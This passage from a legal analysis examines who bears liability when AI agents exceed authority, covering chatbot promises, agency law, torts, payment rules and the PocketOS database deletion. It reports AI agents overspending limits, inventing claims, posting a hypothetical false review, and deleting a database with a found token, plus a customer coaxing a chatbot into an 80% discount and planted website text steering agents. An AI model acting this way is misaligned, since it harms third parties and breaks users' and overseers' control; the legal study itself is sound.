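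The objection works well for a search box or a checkout page, but less well for a chatbot with a name and a job. In 2026 Zack Giacomelli exchanged texts with "Quinn" about selling a 2021 BMW back to a dealership in Toronto (Carscoops, *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price*, 2026). Quinn offered $27,162.79 and made an appointment for that afternoon. An employee then phoned to say that Quinn was a chatbot, that the offer was invalid and that the car was worth closer to $20,000. The software had wrongly used the balance of Giacomelli's car loan as the purchase price.

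The dealership honoured the offer after CBC News asked about it, so no court ruled. Giacomelli thought he was dealing with a dealership and one of its representatives, a perception Mik considers unlikely, and he was wrong only about what kind of representative it was. The dealership had put Quinn in the position of someone who negotiates purchases, and a price about a third above its valuation is high but not absurd in the used-car trade. Giacomelli would have had a good claim based on apparent authority if the exchange amounted to a finished agreement and not just an invitation to come in and make one.

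The dealership has since decided that only human employees will present buy-back offers and that it will tell customers when they are talking to AI. If it makes both points clear, customers will have much less reason to believe that the chatbot has authority to buy a car.

A user's own AI agent may also look like a separate party. If a payment message indicates that an AI agent is involved, the seller can see both a customer and software acting for that customer. Mik's doubt about two AI agents dealing with each other then becomes a question of what the seller's system received and what a reasonable business would have concluded from it. This question seems manageable, because courts already judge what a company believed when no single employee knew everything.

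Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that apparent authority should generally bind businesses to their chatbots' promises, because businesses choose and can supervise the systems, while customers can't tell which promises someone has authorised. One of the examples, however, shows the argument's limits. According to a Reddit post from February 2026, a customer of a small British firm spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise a discount to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

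Apparent authority protects only reasonable beliefs, and a customer who has to spend an hour talking a chatbot into an 80% discount has good reason to doubt that its owner agrees. Hinojosa accepts that the customer's conduct makes this case simpler, but would not let businesses rely on standard disclaimers. That is sensible when the disclaimer is buried in the website's terms, but it goes too far when the chat window plainly warns that staff must approve every discount, because a customer who has read that warning can't reasonably believe the chatbot can grant one alone.

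### *Moffatt v Air Canada* and later rulings

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise did not rely on apparent authority. Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the website ruled out retroactive bereavement discounts, and Air Canada refused to give him one. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, Moffatt claimed C$880, the difference between the fares.

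British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case in February 2024 and awarded damages, which Thompson (2024) reports as C$650.88 in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. The airline had denied liability for its representatives. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot, which was part of the airline's website, was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission".

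The argument would have been weak even if Rivers had accepted that the chatbot was separate from the airline. An employee at the ticket desk is a separate person from the airline, and the airline can still be liable for what the employee tells passengers.

Rivers decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, a tort. McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) lists what Moffatt had to show: the airline owed him a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, he reasonably relied on it, and he lost money as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and asked why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

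This makes *Moffatt* weaker support for binding companies to their chatbots' contracts than people often assume. Rivers did not hold that Air Canada had made a contract on the chatbot's terms, and a company can defend a negligence claim by proving that it was careful. McCarthy Tétrault notes that Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and could have tried to show how it had trained and tested the system. Air Canada also does not seem to have relied on any disclaimer in its terms. An airline that proved careful training and testing and relied on a disclaimer might have won. If Moffatt had instead proved apparent authority, careful testing would not have been a defence, because the issue would have been what the airline led him to believe.

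The case is also a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, but PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (July 2026) still used it as its leading example of liability for invented policies.

An older American case, *State Farm v Bockhorst* (1972), is closer to a contract made by software. A federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. The judges reasoned that a computer operates only on the information and directions its programmers supply, so any mistake was a human one. That reasoning is hard to apply to a language model, whose programmers never wrote a rule about the promise it made. But an equally good reason for the result is that the insurer's customer could not have known how the computer worked.

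A Chinese court, by contrast, declined to enforce a promise made by a general-purpose chatbot. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked the chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he challenged the answer, it said it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, City News Service reports. The court rejected the claim because an AI system is not a legal subject and cannot make a binding expression of intent. According to Sixth Tone, the court added that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf. Neither side appealed, and the law firm Gowling WLG says the judgment is final.

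An American court would probably have reached the same result through apparent authority, since no reasonable user would think that a developer had authorised its chatbot to grant compensation. Taken alone, the Chinese court's reason about legal status would also invalidate sales made through an online shop's ordering system, which are binding even though the system is not a legal subject. The lack of authorisation is a better reason because it distinguishes a chatbot that answers general questions from one that a business has set up to sell things.

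### Estoppel and hidden parties

In the original trip case, the seller saw only the user's own account, name and card, so it thought it was dealing with the user personally. Mik's objection applies here in reverse. The seller didn't know there was an agent, so it had no belief about an agent's authority.

Estoppel under section 2.05 covers this situation better. It makes a person liable to a third party who justifiably changes position to their detriment because they believe a transaction is on that person's account. The person must have caused the belief intentionally or carelessly, or have known of it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it. Estoppel resembles apparent authority, as Open Casebook's *Estoppel* explains, but the seller must also show a loss from relying on the appearance of authority.

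The seller could argue that the user was careless to give software a card that could pay $3,400 when a prepaid card would have stopped the purchase. The user might reply that the provider advertised a spending limit and that relying on it was sensible. The seller's better argument is that the user intended orders from this account to look like the user's own, even though the user did not intend this one. If the seller held a place on the trip and turned other customers away, it would probably win. Under ordinary contract law, the seller could also rely on the order's normal appearance, and many websites' terms make account holders responsible for whatever happens through their accounts.

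If the user cancels within the hour, it matters whether the seller relies on estoppel or apparent authority. The seller may put the place back on sale and lose nothing, in which case estoppel fails. Apparent authority requires no loss, so it would have bound the user from the moment of purchase, and the non-refundable terms would apply. Oddly, a user whose AI agent identified itself, but not its limit, could then be worse off than one whose AI agent stayed hidden. A court would probably avoid this result by treating an order from the user's account as the user's own. Cancelling promptly is still worthwhile, because a user who sees the alert and does nothing may become liable for leaving the seller's mistake uncorrected.

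Section 2.06 deals with undisclosed principals, whose existence the third party doesn't know about. A user could be one if a provider bought trips in its own name and then charged its users. The seller would then know the agent but not the user, the reverse of the original trip case.

Apparent authority can't help the seller here either, because the seller has never heard of the user and so can't trace any belief about the agent's authority to them. But an undisclosed principal may not rely on secret instructions that reduce the agent's authority below what a third party would reasonably have expected had it known the facts. If travel assistants normally have authority to book trips at $3,400, the $2,000 limit would not protect the user. The provider would also be liable because, as Ham notes, section 6.03 makes an agent who conceals the principal a party to the contract. The user would have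 a claim against the provider for ignoring the limit.

### Taking the trip after all

A user who is not bound by the contract can still choose to accept it. Section 4.01 defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". The act then has the same effect as if the agent had been authorised. The user can ratify by telling the seller that the booking stands, or through conduct that justifies assuming consent, such as getting on the plane.

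The user must know what they are accepting. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Ratification* requires a conscious and affirmative decision made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". If the AI agent reported only "Your trip is booked", and the user first saw the price on a card statement after coming home, taking the trip did not ratify the price. The user would still have benefited at the seller's expense, so a court could order them to pay what the trip was reasonably worth, which might well be close to $3,400.

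A user's silence usually does not ratify an unauthorized contract, but it can. DeMott gives the example of a principal who knows from past dealings that the third party will take silence as acceptance. Keeping a benefit can also count as ratification. A user who discovers an unwanted printer, learns what the AI agent paid for it and uses it for two months has probably ratified the purchase.

Accepting money from someone outside an unauthorized deal does not necessarily ratify it. In *Siener v Zeff* (2008), a Colorado lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without authority and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects lawyers' clients, and the other driver's insurer argued that this ratified the settlement. The court would not assume this without further investigation, because the documents the client signed did not state that taking the payment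 would ratify the settlement. A trip buyer who accepts a $200 goodwill credit from the provider should likewise still be able to dispute the booking.

The user can't ratify only the favorable parts of a contract. They can't take the $3,400 trip and pay $2,000 for it, or keep the flights from a package and reject the hotel, because the seller never agreed to those terms. If the AI agent made separate contracts, paying an airline $1,500 and a hotel $1,900, the user could accept one and refuse the other. Most legal systems bar partial ratification, though DeMott reports that Dutch law may oblige a third party to accept it to limit its own losses.

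A user who ratifies a deal also becomes responsible for how the agent got it. If an AI agent obtained a lower room rate by falsely claiming that the user was travelling to a funeral, and the user ratified the booking, the user would face the legal consequences of the lie. This is a realistic problem, since Gervais and Nay's negotiating agents invented budget limits without anyone telling them to. A careful user would want to read the agent's messages before accepting an unusually good bargain.

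The power to ratify is valuable because the user can wait, then accept the booking if similar trips rise to $4,000 or reject it if they fall to $2,600. DeMott compares this to holding an option at the third party's expense. American law reduces the unfairness by allowing the seller to withdraw at any time before ratification. Under English law, ratification takes effect from the date of the original contract and overrides the seller's withdrawal, although the user must ratify within a reasonable time. In Germany, the seller can demand a decision, and two weeks of silence count as a refusal. The German rule seems best suited to automated purchases, since a seller's system could send the demand as soon as it detected that the agent lacked authority.

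If the user ratifies the contract, the provider may escape liability to the user, because ratification normally releases an agent from the principal's claim for exceeding authority. The agent is not released if the principal ratified only to avoid a loss. In the Restatement's illustration, an agent lends the principal's money without authority, and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal can file a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what they can without releasing the agent.

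A trip buyer who travels because the seller refuses to return the $3,400 is in much the same position and should keep the claim against the provider. A buyer who could have had a full refund but chose to travel because the hotel looked appealing is not in that position. Under French and Belgian law, a principal can avoid the uncertainty by expressly reserving the claim against the agent when ratifying the contract.

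The definition of ratification requires an act "done by another", which is difficult to apply to software. The American Law Institute describes a Ninth Circuit case in which a plaintiff argued that five defendants had ratified another firm's unlawful text message. The court held that nobody can ratify the act of someone who was neither their agent nor claiming to be. Read strictly, that holding would prevent a user from ratifying a purchase by software that is not a person. This problem does not arise if the provider is the agent, because a company that places orders for its users claims to act for them. It also does not arise if the software is the user's tool, because the order was the user's from the start.

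### The warranty of authority and the missing defendant

If the seller fails at every step, the contract does not bind the user. If the agent is human, the seller then has a claim against the agent under section 6.10 for breach of the warranty of authority, the agent's implied promise that it had the power to make the contract. The rule comes from *Collen v Wright* (1857), in which an English land agent signed a farm lease for an owner who had not authorised it. The agent was liable to the tenant whether or not he had been negligent. The rule is just as strict today, and Ham explains in *Breach of Warranty of Authority* that an agent who honestly believed they had authority is still liable. Singapore Law Watch describes the same liability in Singapore.

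The seller can claim what it lost because the agent lacked authority. PolicyRisk's *Breach Warranty of Authority* reproduces a Guam statute, copied from California's, that sets damages at the amount the seller could have recovered and collected from the principal. If the seller expected $3,400 for a trip and resold it for $2,600, a human agent would owe $800. The statute adds the reasonable cost of suing the principal in good faith, so a seller that had also spent $500 on a failed case against the user could claim $1,300. Because damages depend on what the seller could have collected, the agent would owe correspondingly less if the user had no money.

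The agent avoids this liability if the principal ratifies, if the agent gives notice that it makes no promise about its authority, or if the third party knows that the authority is missing. Ham stresses that the third party must actually know, and that carelessness is not enough. If a seller's system stored the $2,000 mandate but nobody read it, the seller could therefore lose against the user, because it should have noticed the limit, and still win against the provider, because it did not know about it. The provider would answer that a company knows what is in its own order system, and a court would have to decide whether that is true when no human saw the information.

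If apparent authority binds the principal, the agent had the power to make the contract and did not breach its warranty of authority, so the seller sues the principal. If nothing binds the principal, the seller sues the agent. In either case, the party the seller sues may be unable to pay. Rasmusen (2004) thinks the most interesting cases in agency law are those where the agent can't pay or should not bear the risk, because the principal and the third party then have to share the loss.

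When the agent is software, that exceptional case always applies. Suppose that a user runs a downloaded model at home, without a provider, and the model emails a small guesthouse and books a $3,400 stay for the user without authority. The guesthouse has never heard from the user, so its only evidence of authority is the model's email. Agency law gives it no claim against the user unless it can show that the user was careless in letting the system write to strangers. A human assistant who had sent the same email would owe the $800, but the software is not liable, so the guesthouse bears the loss.

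The gap is narrower than it appears. An electronic-transactions statute would probably attribute the email to the user. If a hosted service had sent it, the provider could be the agent and owe the $800 itself. A provider could have its software disclaim any warranty of authority, but sellers might then refuse its orders or insist on confirming each one with the customer.

But holding the user to the contract leaves the user, instead of the seller, without an agent to sue. A user who has to pay $3,400 would normally recover the excess from the human agent who broke the instruction, but software can't pay the user or the guesthouse. Agency law can be generous to innocent sellers because it assumes that the principal has this claim. It can also release innocent principals, on the assumption that the seller has a warranty claim against the agent. Proposals to make the system itself liable try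 to restore one or both of these claims.

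## Who answers when an AI agent acting beyond its authority causes harm

The warranty of authority protects only people who tried to make a contract, but an AI agent can also harm people who had no dealings with it. Suppose the trip buyer tells the AI agent to get the $3,400 back, and it posts a false review saying the rooms have bedbugs to pressure the hotel. Guests cancel, and the hotel loses $20,000. The user never mentioned reviews and would have refused if the system had asked. A human assistant who did this would have committed a tort and would owe the hotel $20,000. The software can't owe anything, so the hotel needs a claim against the user or the provider.

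### Vicarious liability and its limits

Section 7.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement separates two grounds for holding a principal liable. A principal who personally did wrong, such as by ordering the act or choosing the agent carelessly, is liable for that wrong. Otherwise the principal is liable only vicariously, for the agent's wrong.

An employer is liable under section 7.07 only if an employee commits a tort, and an AI agent cannot commit one because it has no legal duties. A court might still treat the review as a tort because it would be one if a human had written it, but the hotel would also have to show something like an employer's control over the work. People who hire an independent contractor are usually not liable for the contractor's methods, so a homeowner does not normally pay if a roofer's ladder falls on a neighbour's car. The trip buyer set a goal and left the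 method to the system, which is more like hiring a roofer than employing a driver. The provider had much more control over the method than the buyer did.

An act can fall within the scope of employment even if the employer never authorised it, so the user could not escape liability just by proving that nobody authorised the review.

Section 7.08 makes a principal liable when an agent, whether or not an employee, uses apparent authority to commit a tort or conceal one. H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025), a teaching summary of these rules, gives the example of a seller who tells customers that an agent will help sell a bike. The agent falsely tells them the bike is made of vibranium, a fictional metal, and the seller is liable for the fraud. This rule could cover a business whose AI agent lies to customers in the business's name. It would not help the hotel if the AI agent posted the review under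 an invented name, because no reader would have connected the review with the user.

### Can software go on a frolic?

In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English judge told a jury that a master is not liable for a servant who is "going on a frolic of his own". American courts usually look at motive, and treat an employee's tort as outside the scope of employment if the employee acted wholly for personal reasons (Geistfeld, 2024). Geistfeld criticises this test because it almost always prevents victims of sexual assault at work from recovering damages from the employer, even if the job created the conditions for the assault.

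Lior argues in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) that software never acts for personal reasons. A human employee has a private life, but an AI system serves its principal the whole time it is switched on. It may be too loyal, like a robot that tries to reach through its own head when told to touch its left ear with its right hand. The bedbug review fits this description because it was a dishonest attempt to do the assigned job.

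However, an AI agent can also end up serving someone else. If a rival hotel had planted text on its own website telling visiting AI agents to complain about bedbugs, the review would have served the rival. Lior would treat a hacker who takes control of a system as its temporary principal. Because victims can rarely find the hacker, Lior would have them look to the designer or manufacturer rather than the owner, who could do little to prevent the attack. This is sensible, but in accepting it Lior concedes that an owner should not have to pay for everything the system does.

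A court could avoid the question of motive by checking the system's records for a chain of steps from the user's task to the harmful act. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a test of this kind. The bedbug case has an obvious chain, from recovering the money to putting pressure on the hotel to posting the review. There would be no such chain if the system had posted complaints about hotels the user had never visited.

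Yao calls the second kind of behaviour a "computational frolic" and would release the user from liability for it, as the law releases an employer whose employee goes on a frolic. The victim of an employee's frolic can still sue the employee, so Yao would let the victim of a computational frolic sue the developer. If a court released the user but did not allow the claim against the developer, the victim would have nobody to sue.

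### Treating the system as an employee

Lior would make the people who control an AI system strictly liable for the harm it causes, even if they had been careful, just as employers are liable for their employees. Lior calls AI systems "judgment-proof" agents because they have no assets to pay a court judgment. Lior argues that their principals should pay because they can train, monitor and insure the systems.

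This rule would also affect how much people use AI systems. A shopping mall that runs a patrol robot with reasonable care pays nothing for accidents under negligence law, whether the robot patrols for two hours a day or twenty. Under strict liability, the mall pays for every accident the robot causes, so it has a reason to consider whether extra patrols are worth the risk.

The difficulty is identifying the principal. Israel's agency statute focuses on who sent the agent on its mission, while the American definition focuses on control. Lior prefers control, because an AI system provides a continuing service and may not have a single mission. In an example based on a real accident, a mall's patrol robot runs over a small child. The mall is the principal because it chose the route and could monitor the robot. If the designer knew about the malfunction and failed to update the software, the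 designer is a principal too, and the victim could collect the full amount from either.

This rule would favor the hotel but might hurt the user, because the hotel could collect the whole $20,000 from the user, who would then have to pursue the provider for its share. Lior also opposes naming the principal in advance by statute, since control varies from case to case. The rule is therefore less useful for insurance, because neither the user nor the provider can be sure beforehand which of them needs cover.

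As Lior recognises, the liability in this scheme is not really vicarious. The system cannot be liable, so its principal is "primarily" liable, which matters because some insurance policies cover only vicarious liability. The comparison with employment therefore supports the scheme less than it seems to, since the scheme amounts to strict liability for whoever controls the system. Applying it to consumers needs a separate justification, because they have much less control than employers.

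### Objective standards for agents without intentions

Some legal rules depend on the defendant's state of mind. In American defamation law, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that hacking statutes are also hard to apply to AI agents, because the main federal statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally.

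*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two ways for courts to handle AI programs' lack of intentions. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They could also hold the people who design and use the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care, where the law would require knowledge or recklessness from a human. If human agents already face a stricter standard, it would apply to software too. A company that replaces a human financial adviser with an AI agent would still owe its clients a fiduciary's high standard of care, because using a machine should not lighten anyone's duty.

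Ayres and Balkin's proposal would sometimes treat software more strictly than people. A volunteer who carelessly repeats a false rumour about a senator is not liable without actual malice, but if an AI agent posts the same rumour on its own, its provider or user could be liable for carelessness alone. Ayres and Balkin defend the difference by pointing out that the malice rule exists to stop fear of lawsuits from silencing people, and software has no such fear. But the companies that run it do, and they could respond by making their models refuse to discuss politicians at all. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not protect malicious speakers merely because an audience wants to hear them. That is true, but it doesn't address the concern that companies will become too cautious because they fear liability for honest mistakes.

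For defamatory output, Ayres and Balkin compare a language model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist. They mention a lawsuit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist who received the false text had not believed it and OpenAI had warned users about errors. Ayres and Balkin would not let a warning excuse an unreasonable design. Under an objective standard, however, a provider that has taken reasonable care is not liable, so the victim may go uncompensated.

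*The Phantom Agent* proposes a more selective approach, in which courts would weigh several factors before ascribing intentions, and applies it to wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider.

### Careless users and defective systems

The hotel can also argue that the user or provider was itself at fault. Section 7.05 makes a principal liable for carelessly selecting, training, retaining or supervising an agent. H2O's example is a business that hires a pizza driver it knows drives blindfolded. Software is not an agent in this sense, but ordinary negligence law also covers the careless use of equipment.

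A user might be careless if they tell an assistant to "do whatever it takes" to get a refund and let it post online without review, especially if they know it has invented complaints before. Simply asking a well-known assistant to seek a refund is not careless. A claim that the user was careless is more promising against a business that runs AI agents all day and sees their mistakes than against someone booking a holiday.

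The provider is easier to hold liable. American law treats a product's design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm at acceptable cost. Here the alternative is a message asking for the user's approval before the system publishes anything. The user could have read it in a few seconds, and it would have saved the hotel $20,000.

The provider could reply that nobody could have predicted a refund request would lead to a story about bedbugs. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that this reasoning misallocates responsibility. Courts generally require only the type of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. A company that lets its software publish text can foresee that some of it will be false and damaging. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care, but points out that it does not show how to divide the loss between a user and several companies.

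American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app's design proceed. The ruling was preliminary, and the judge distinguished defects in the app from the ideas expressed in its conversations. A false review is expression, so the hotel should base its claim on the missing approval step.

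A more serious limit is that negligence and product liability law mainly compensate people for injuries and damaged property. Courts usually refuse to compensate a purely financial loss if the claimant has no contract with the defendant. Defamation is an exception, which helps the hotel. If the AI agent had instead reserved 40 rooms under false names and nobody had turned up, a negligence claim for the lost income would probably fail. AI agents that shop, book and send messages mostly cause financial losses, so this limit will often matter.

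### Tool use, joint planning and autonomous drift

Yao would divide the loss according to how the user and the system planned the harmful step. In tool use, the user controls each step, as with a text editor. In joint planning, one side sets the goal or gives advice and the other works out how to act on it. In autonomous drift, the system replaces the user's goal with one the user never saw. A single incident can move between these categories, so courts should classify the step that caused the harm.

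In one of Yao's examples of joint planning, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. In another example, lawyers filed a court brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

| How the harmful step came about | Example | Where Yao puts the loss |
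|---|---|---|
| The user controls each step. | A person edits a document with software. | On the maker if the software is defective. |
| The user sets a goal, and the system chooses the means. | The Davos sponsorship | On the developer or operator if there were no spending caps or approval steps. A user who knowingly gave broad authority shares it. |
| The system gives advice, and a person follows it. | The invented cases | On the professional who failed to check, unless the system hid its uncertainty. |
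| The system drifts to a goal the user never saw. | A companion chatbot begins to encourage self-harm. | On the developer, under strict product liability. |

The bedbug review belongs in the second row because the system chose a bad way to pursue the user's goal. The provider would probably bear most of the loss because it let the system publish an accusation without approval. The user's share might increase if the user had deliberately switched on a fully autonomous mode. But Yao would not treat permission to send automatic replies as permission to invent damaging claims about other people.

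Yao supports the result in the second row by comparing the AI agent to an independent contractor, whose client is usually not liable for the contractor's methods. Because software cannot pay for its own torts as a human contractor does, Yao shifts the loss to the developer, which is like making a van manufacturer pay for a plumber's driving. The comparison works better if the contractor is a provider that hosts the AI agent and the software is its equipment, because the provider should then pay if its work harms someone.

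The scheme also relies on detailed logs, which the provider usually controls. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or incomplete. That would help in the hardest cases, where the choice between the second and fourth rows depends on whether the system was still working toward the user's goal. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the scheme against court decisions.

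### The defence that the AI acted on its own

In California, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) refers to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

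The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can blame any other "person or entity". A provider therefore may not argue that the AI agent wrote the bedbug review by itself, but it may use much the same evidence to argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to write it. The hotel still has to prove its claim.

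The ban probably matters more to the frolic argument, because a user who argues that the system had abandoned the task comes close to saying that it caused the harm autonomously. The statute also gives defendants little basis for asking a jury to assign some of the fault to the software, which is not a person.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Ferguson said that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed it doing what someone had told it to do. His argument holds for a system that follows harmful instructions, but it does not settle who is responsible when a system exceeds a $2,000 limit, since nobody told it to.

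Brinsa also notes that the remarks are not law. Ferguson has taken a narrow view of providers' liability. In a 2024 dissent concerning Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, he argued that a company is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to deceive people, not merely because customers could do so. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025.

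BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 September that the agency had since begun an industry-wide inquiry into AI companies over dangers to consumers. According to Forkast, the Congressional Research Service found in July that no federal guidance dealt specifically with AI agents, and a draft bill to register them had not become law. An FTC case might change how a provider designs its products, but it would not decide the hotel's claim for damages.

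The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. According to its introductory text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability in their terms.

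The hotel would still have no claim under the directive, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage or the loss of data they do not use professionally. The directive would help a family whose AI agent deleted their photographs, but not a hotel that lost bookings or a traveller who paid $1,400 too much.

### Who bears an unauthorised payment

If the trip buyer complains to the bank about the $3,400 charge, payment law applies as well as contract law. American rules differ for debit and credit cards, but neither set helps this buyer much.

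For debit cards and bank transfers, Regulation E protects consumers when another person takes money without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. This protection excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or login, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, a consumer who lets a relative or colleague use the card is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission. The consumer therefore bears the loss on both the provider account, which puts the provider in the relative's position, and the tool account, which treats the consumer as having made the payment.

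Federal law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use by someone with apparent authority does not count as unauthorised. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a pilot used a company's fuel card to charge about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights, though the company said it had allowed him to use the card only for other flights. A federal appeals court held that the company had to pay because giving him the card had created apparent authority. Someone who stores a card with an AI agent has done much the same thing. The cardholder has a better argument against liability if a criminal takes over the agent, because the cardholder never gave the criminal the card.

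When an American card issuer accepts a customer's complaint, it usually recovers the money from the merchant through the card network's chargeback rules, especially if nobody verified the online order with the customer. The merchant may therefore lose the $3,400 first and have to contest the chargeback, and none of these rules makes the AI agent's provider pay.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive is more generous to customers. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank, and a record that someone used the card does not necessarily prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A customer who was grossly negligent with login details can lose this protection. But if the bank did not require strong authentication, such as approval in its app, the customer pays nothing unless they acted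 fraudulently. If the merchant's side failed to accept strong authentication, it must compensate the customer's bank.

If a European trip buyer approved €3,400 in the banking app, the payment was authorised. If the AI agent used a stored card without this step, the buyer can argue that consent covered only payments up to €2,000. The bank can answer that the buyer agreed to let the system pay, and the directive does not clearly resolve that dispute. The directive also allows the buyer to claim a refund within eight weeks if the merchant initiated the payment, the authorisation did not state an exact amount, and the charge was higher than the buyer could reasonably have expected.

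A bank refund does not cancel the buyer's contract with the seller. If the booking binds the buyer, the seller can still sue for the price. Contract and agency law determine who is entitled to the money, although payment law often determines who holds it during the dispute.

### Applying the rules to the PocketOS deletion

The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database illustrates how these claims relate, because it harmed both PocketOS, which was using the agent, and PocketOS's customers. Suppose a car-rental business that relied on PocketOS lost $10,000 when its bookings disappeared. The business would probably first claim against PocketOS under their contract. If PocketOS had promised to keep the data safe, it would normally be liable whichever tool caused the failure, subject to any limit on liability in the contract.

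Vicarious liability would not help the rental business, because the coding agent was not an employee. Lior's proposal would make PocketOS liable as a principal because PocketOS assigned the work and decided where the system ran. Cursor, which supplied the coding tool, might be a second principal. If so, the rental business could collect the full $10,000 from either company without proving that anyone was careless.

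In a negligence case, the evidence is more mixed. According to Brinsa, PocketOS had given the coding agent explicit safety rules but had also left the access token where the agent could find it. The backups were stored close enough to the main database to be deleted with it. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the cloud company's platform did not require a second confirmation. PocketOS could argue that the cloud company should not have let a token for managing web addresses delete a database.

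Under Yao's test, this was joint planning rather than drift, because the records connect the deletion to the task of fixing a credentials problem. Because the means were unauthorised and irreversible, much of the responsibility would fall on the companies that could have added an approval step. PocketOS would share that responsibility if it had carelessly given the system too much access. In California, none of these companies could defend itself by arguing that Claude had acted autonomously.

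The rental business would still have to overcome the limit on purely financial losses. It might argue that the lost records were damaged property, but American courts disagree on this point. The EU directive would not help, because this was business data. If the claim succeeded, a jury might assign 40% of the fault to PocketOS, 35% to Cursor and 25% to the cloud company, making their shares $4,000, $3,500 and $2,500. But if the jury found that all three had taken reasonable care, the negligence claim would fail and the rental business would bear the $10,000 loss itself unless its contract covered it.

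## Forms that partial liability of the system could take

In the PocketOS example, a jury could divide the fault among three companies but could not assign any of it to Claude, because software is not a person and cannot owe damages. The law could give the system part of the liability in at least five ways:

1. Liability for the excess: the system answers only for what it did outside its authority.
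2. A share of the fault: a court assigns the system a percentage of the loss, beside the user and the provider.
3. A capped fund: the user or provider sets money aside for the system's dealings, and claimants can take that money but no more.
4. Partial legal capacity: the law treats the system as a person for a few purposes, such as making contracts for a user.
5. An algorithmic corporation: humans own a company, AI systems run it, and the company answers for what they do.

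A legislature could combine these forms, for example by using a fund to pay a percentage share. A capped fund and an algorithmic corporation would leave the software without legal status, but the other forms would change that. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) report in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that AI systems are objects in law everywhere the question has come up. Lawsuits sometimes name an object as the defendant, as when the United States sued 422 casks of wine in 1828, but that procedure only lets a court decide who gets the object when its owner is absent or unknown. It might let a court take a server, but it would not make the software on the server owe anyone money.

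### Liability for the excess alone

A human travel agent who breaks a $2,000 limit by booking a $3,400 trip normally owes only part of the price. If the contract is binding, the agent owes the customer the extra $1,400. If it is not, the agent owes the seller damages under the warranty of authority, which came to $800 in the earlier example. Under this form, the AI system would owe those debts in the agent's place. It would owe nothing for booking a bad hotel for $1,900, because that booking was within its authority.

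Liability for breach of the warranty of authority is strict, so the rule would be easier to apply to software than most rules about wrongdoing. A court would only have to compare the purchase with the user's instructions, without asking what the system believed or whether it took care. This comparison is simple if the user signed a payment mandate with a maximum price. It is much harder if the user asked the system to turn $100,000 into $1 million and the system spent everything on garden lights, because it may not have exceeded its authority.

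The rule also fits contracts better than torts. The $3,400 booking has an authorised part and an excess, but no part of the false review about bedbugs was authorised, so the system would owe the hotel the whole $20,000. For torts, liability for the excess would be partial only in the sense that the system would be liable for some acts and not others.

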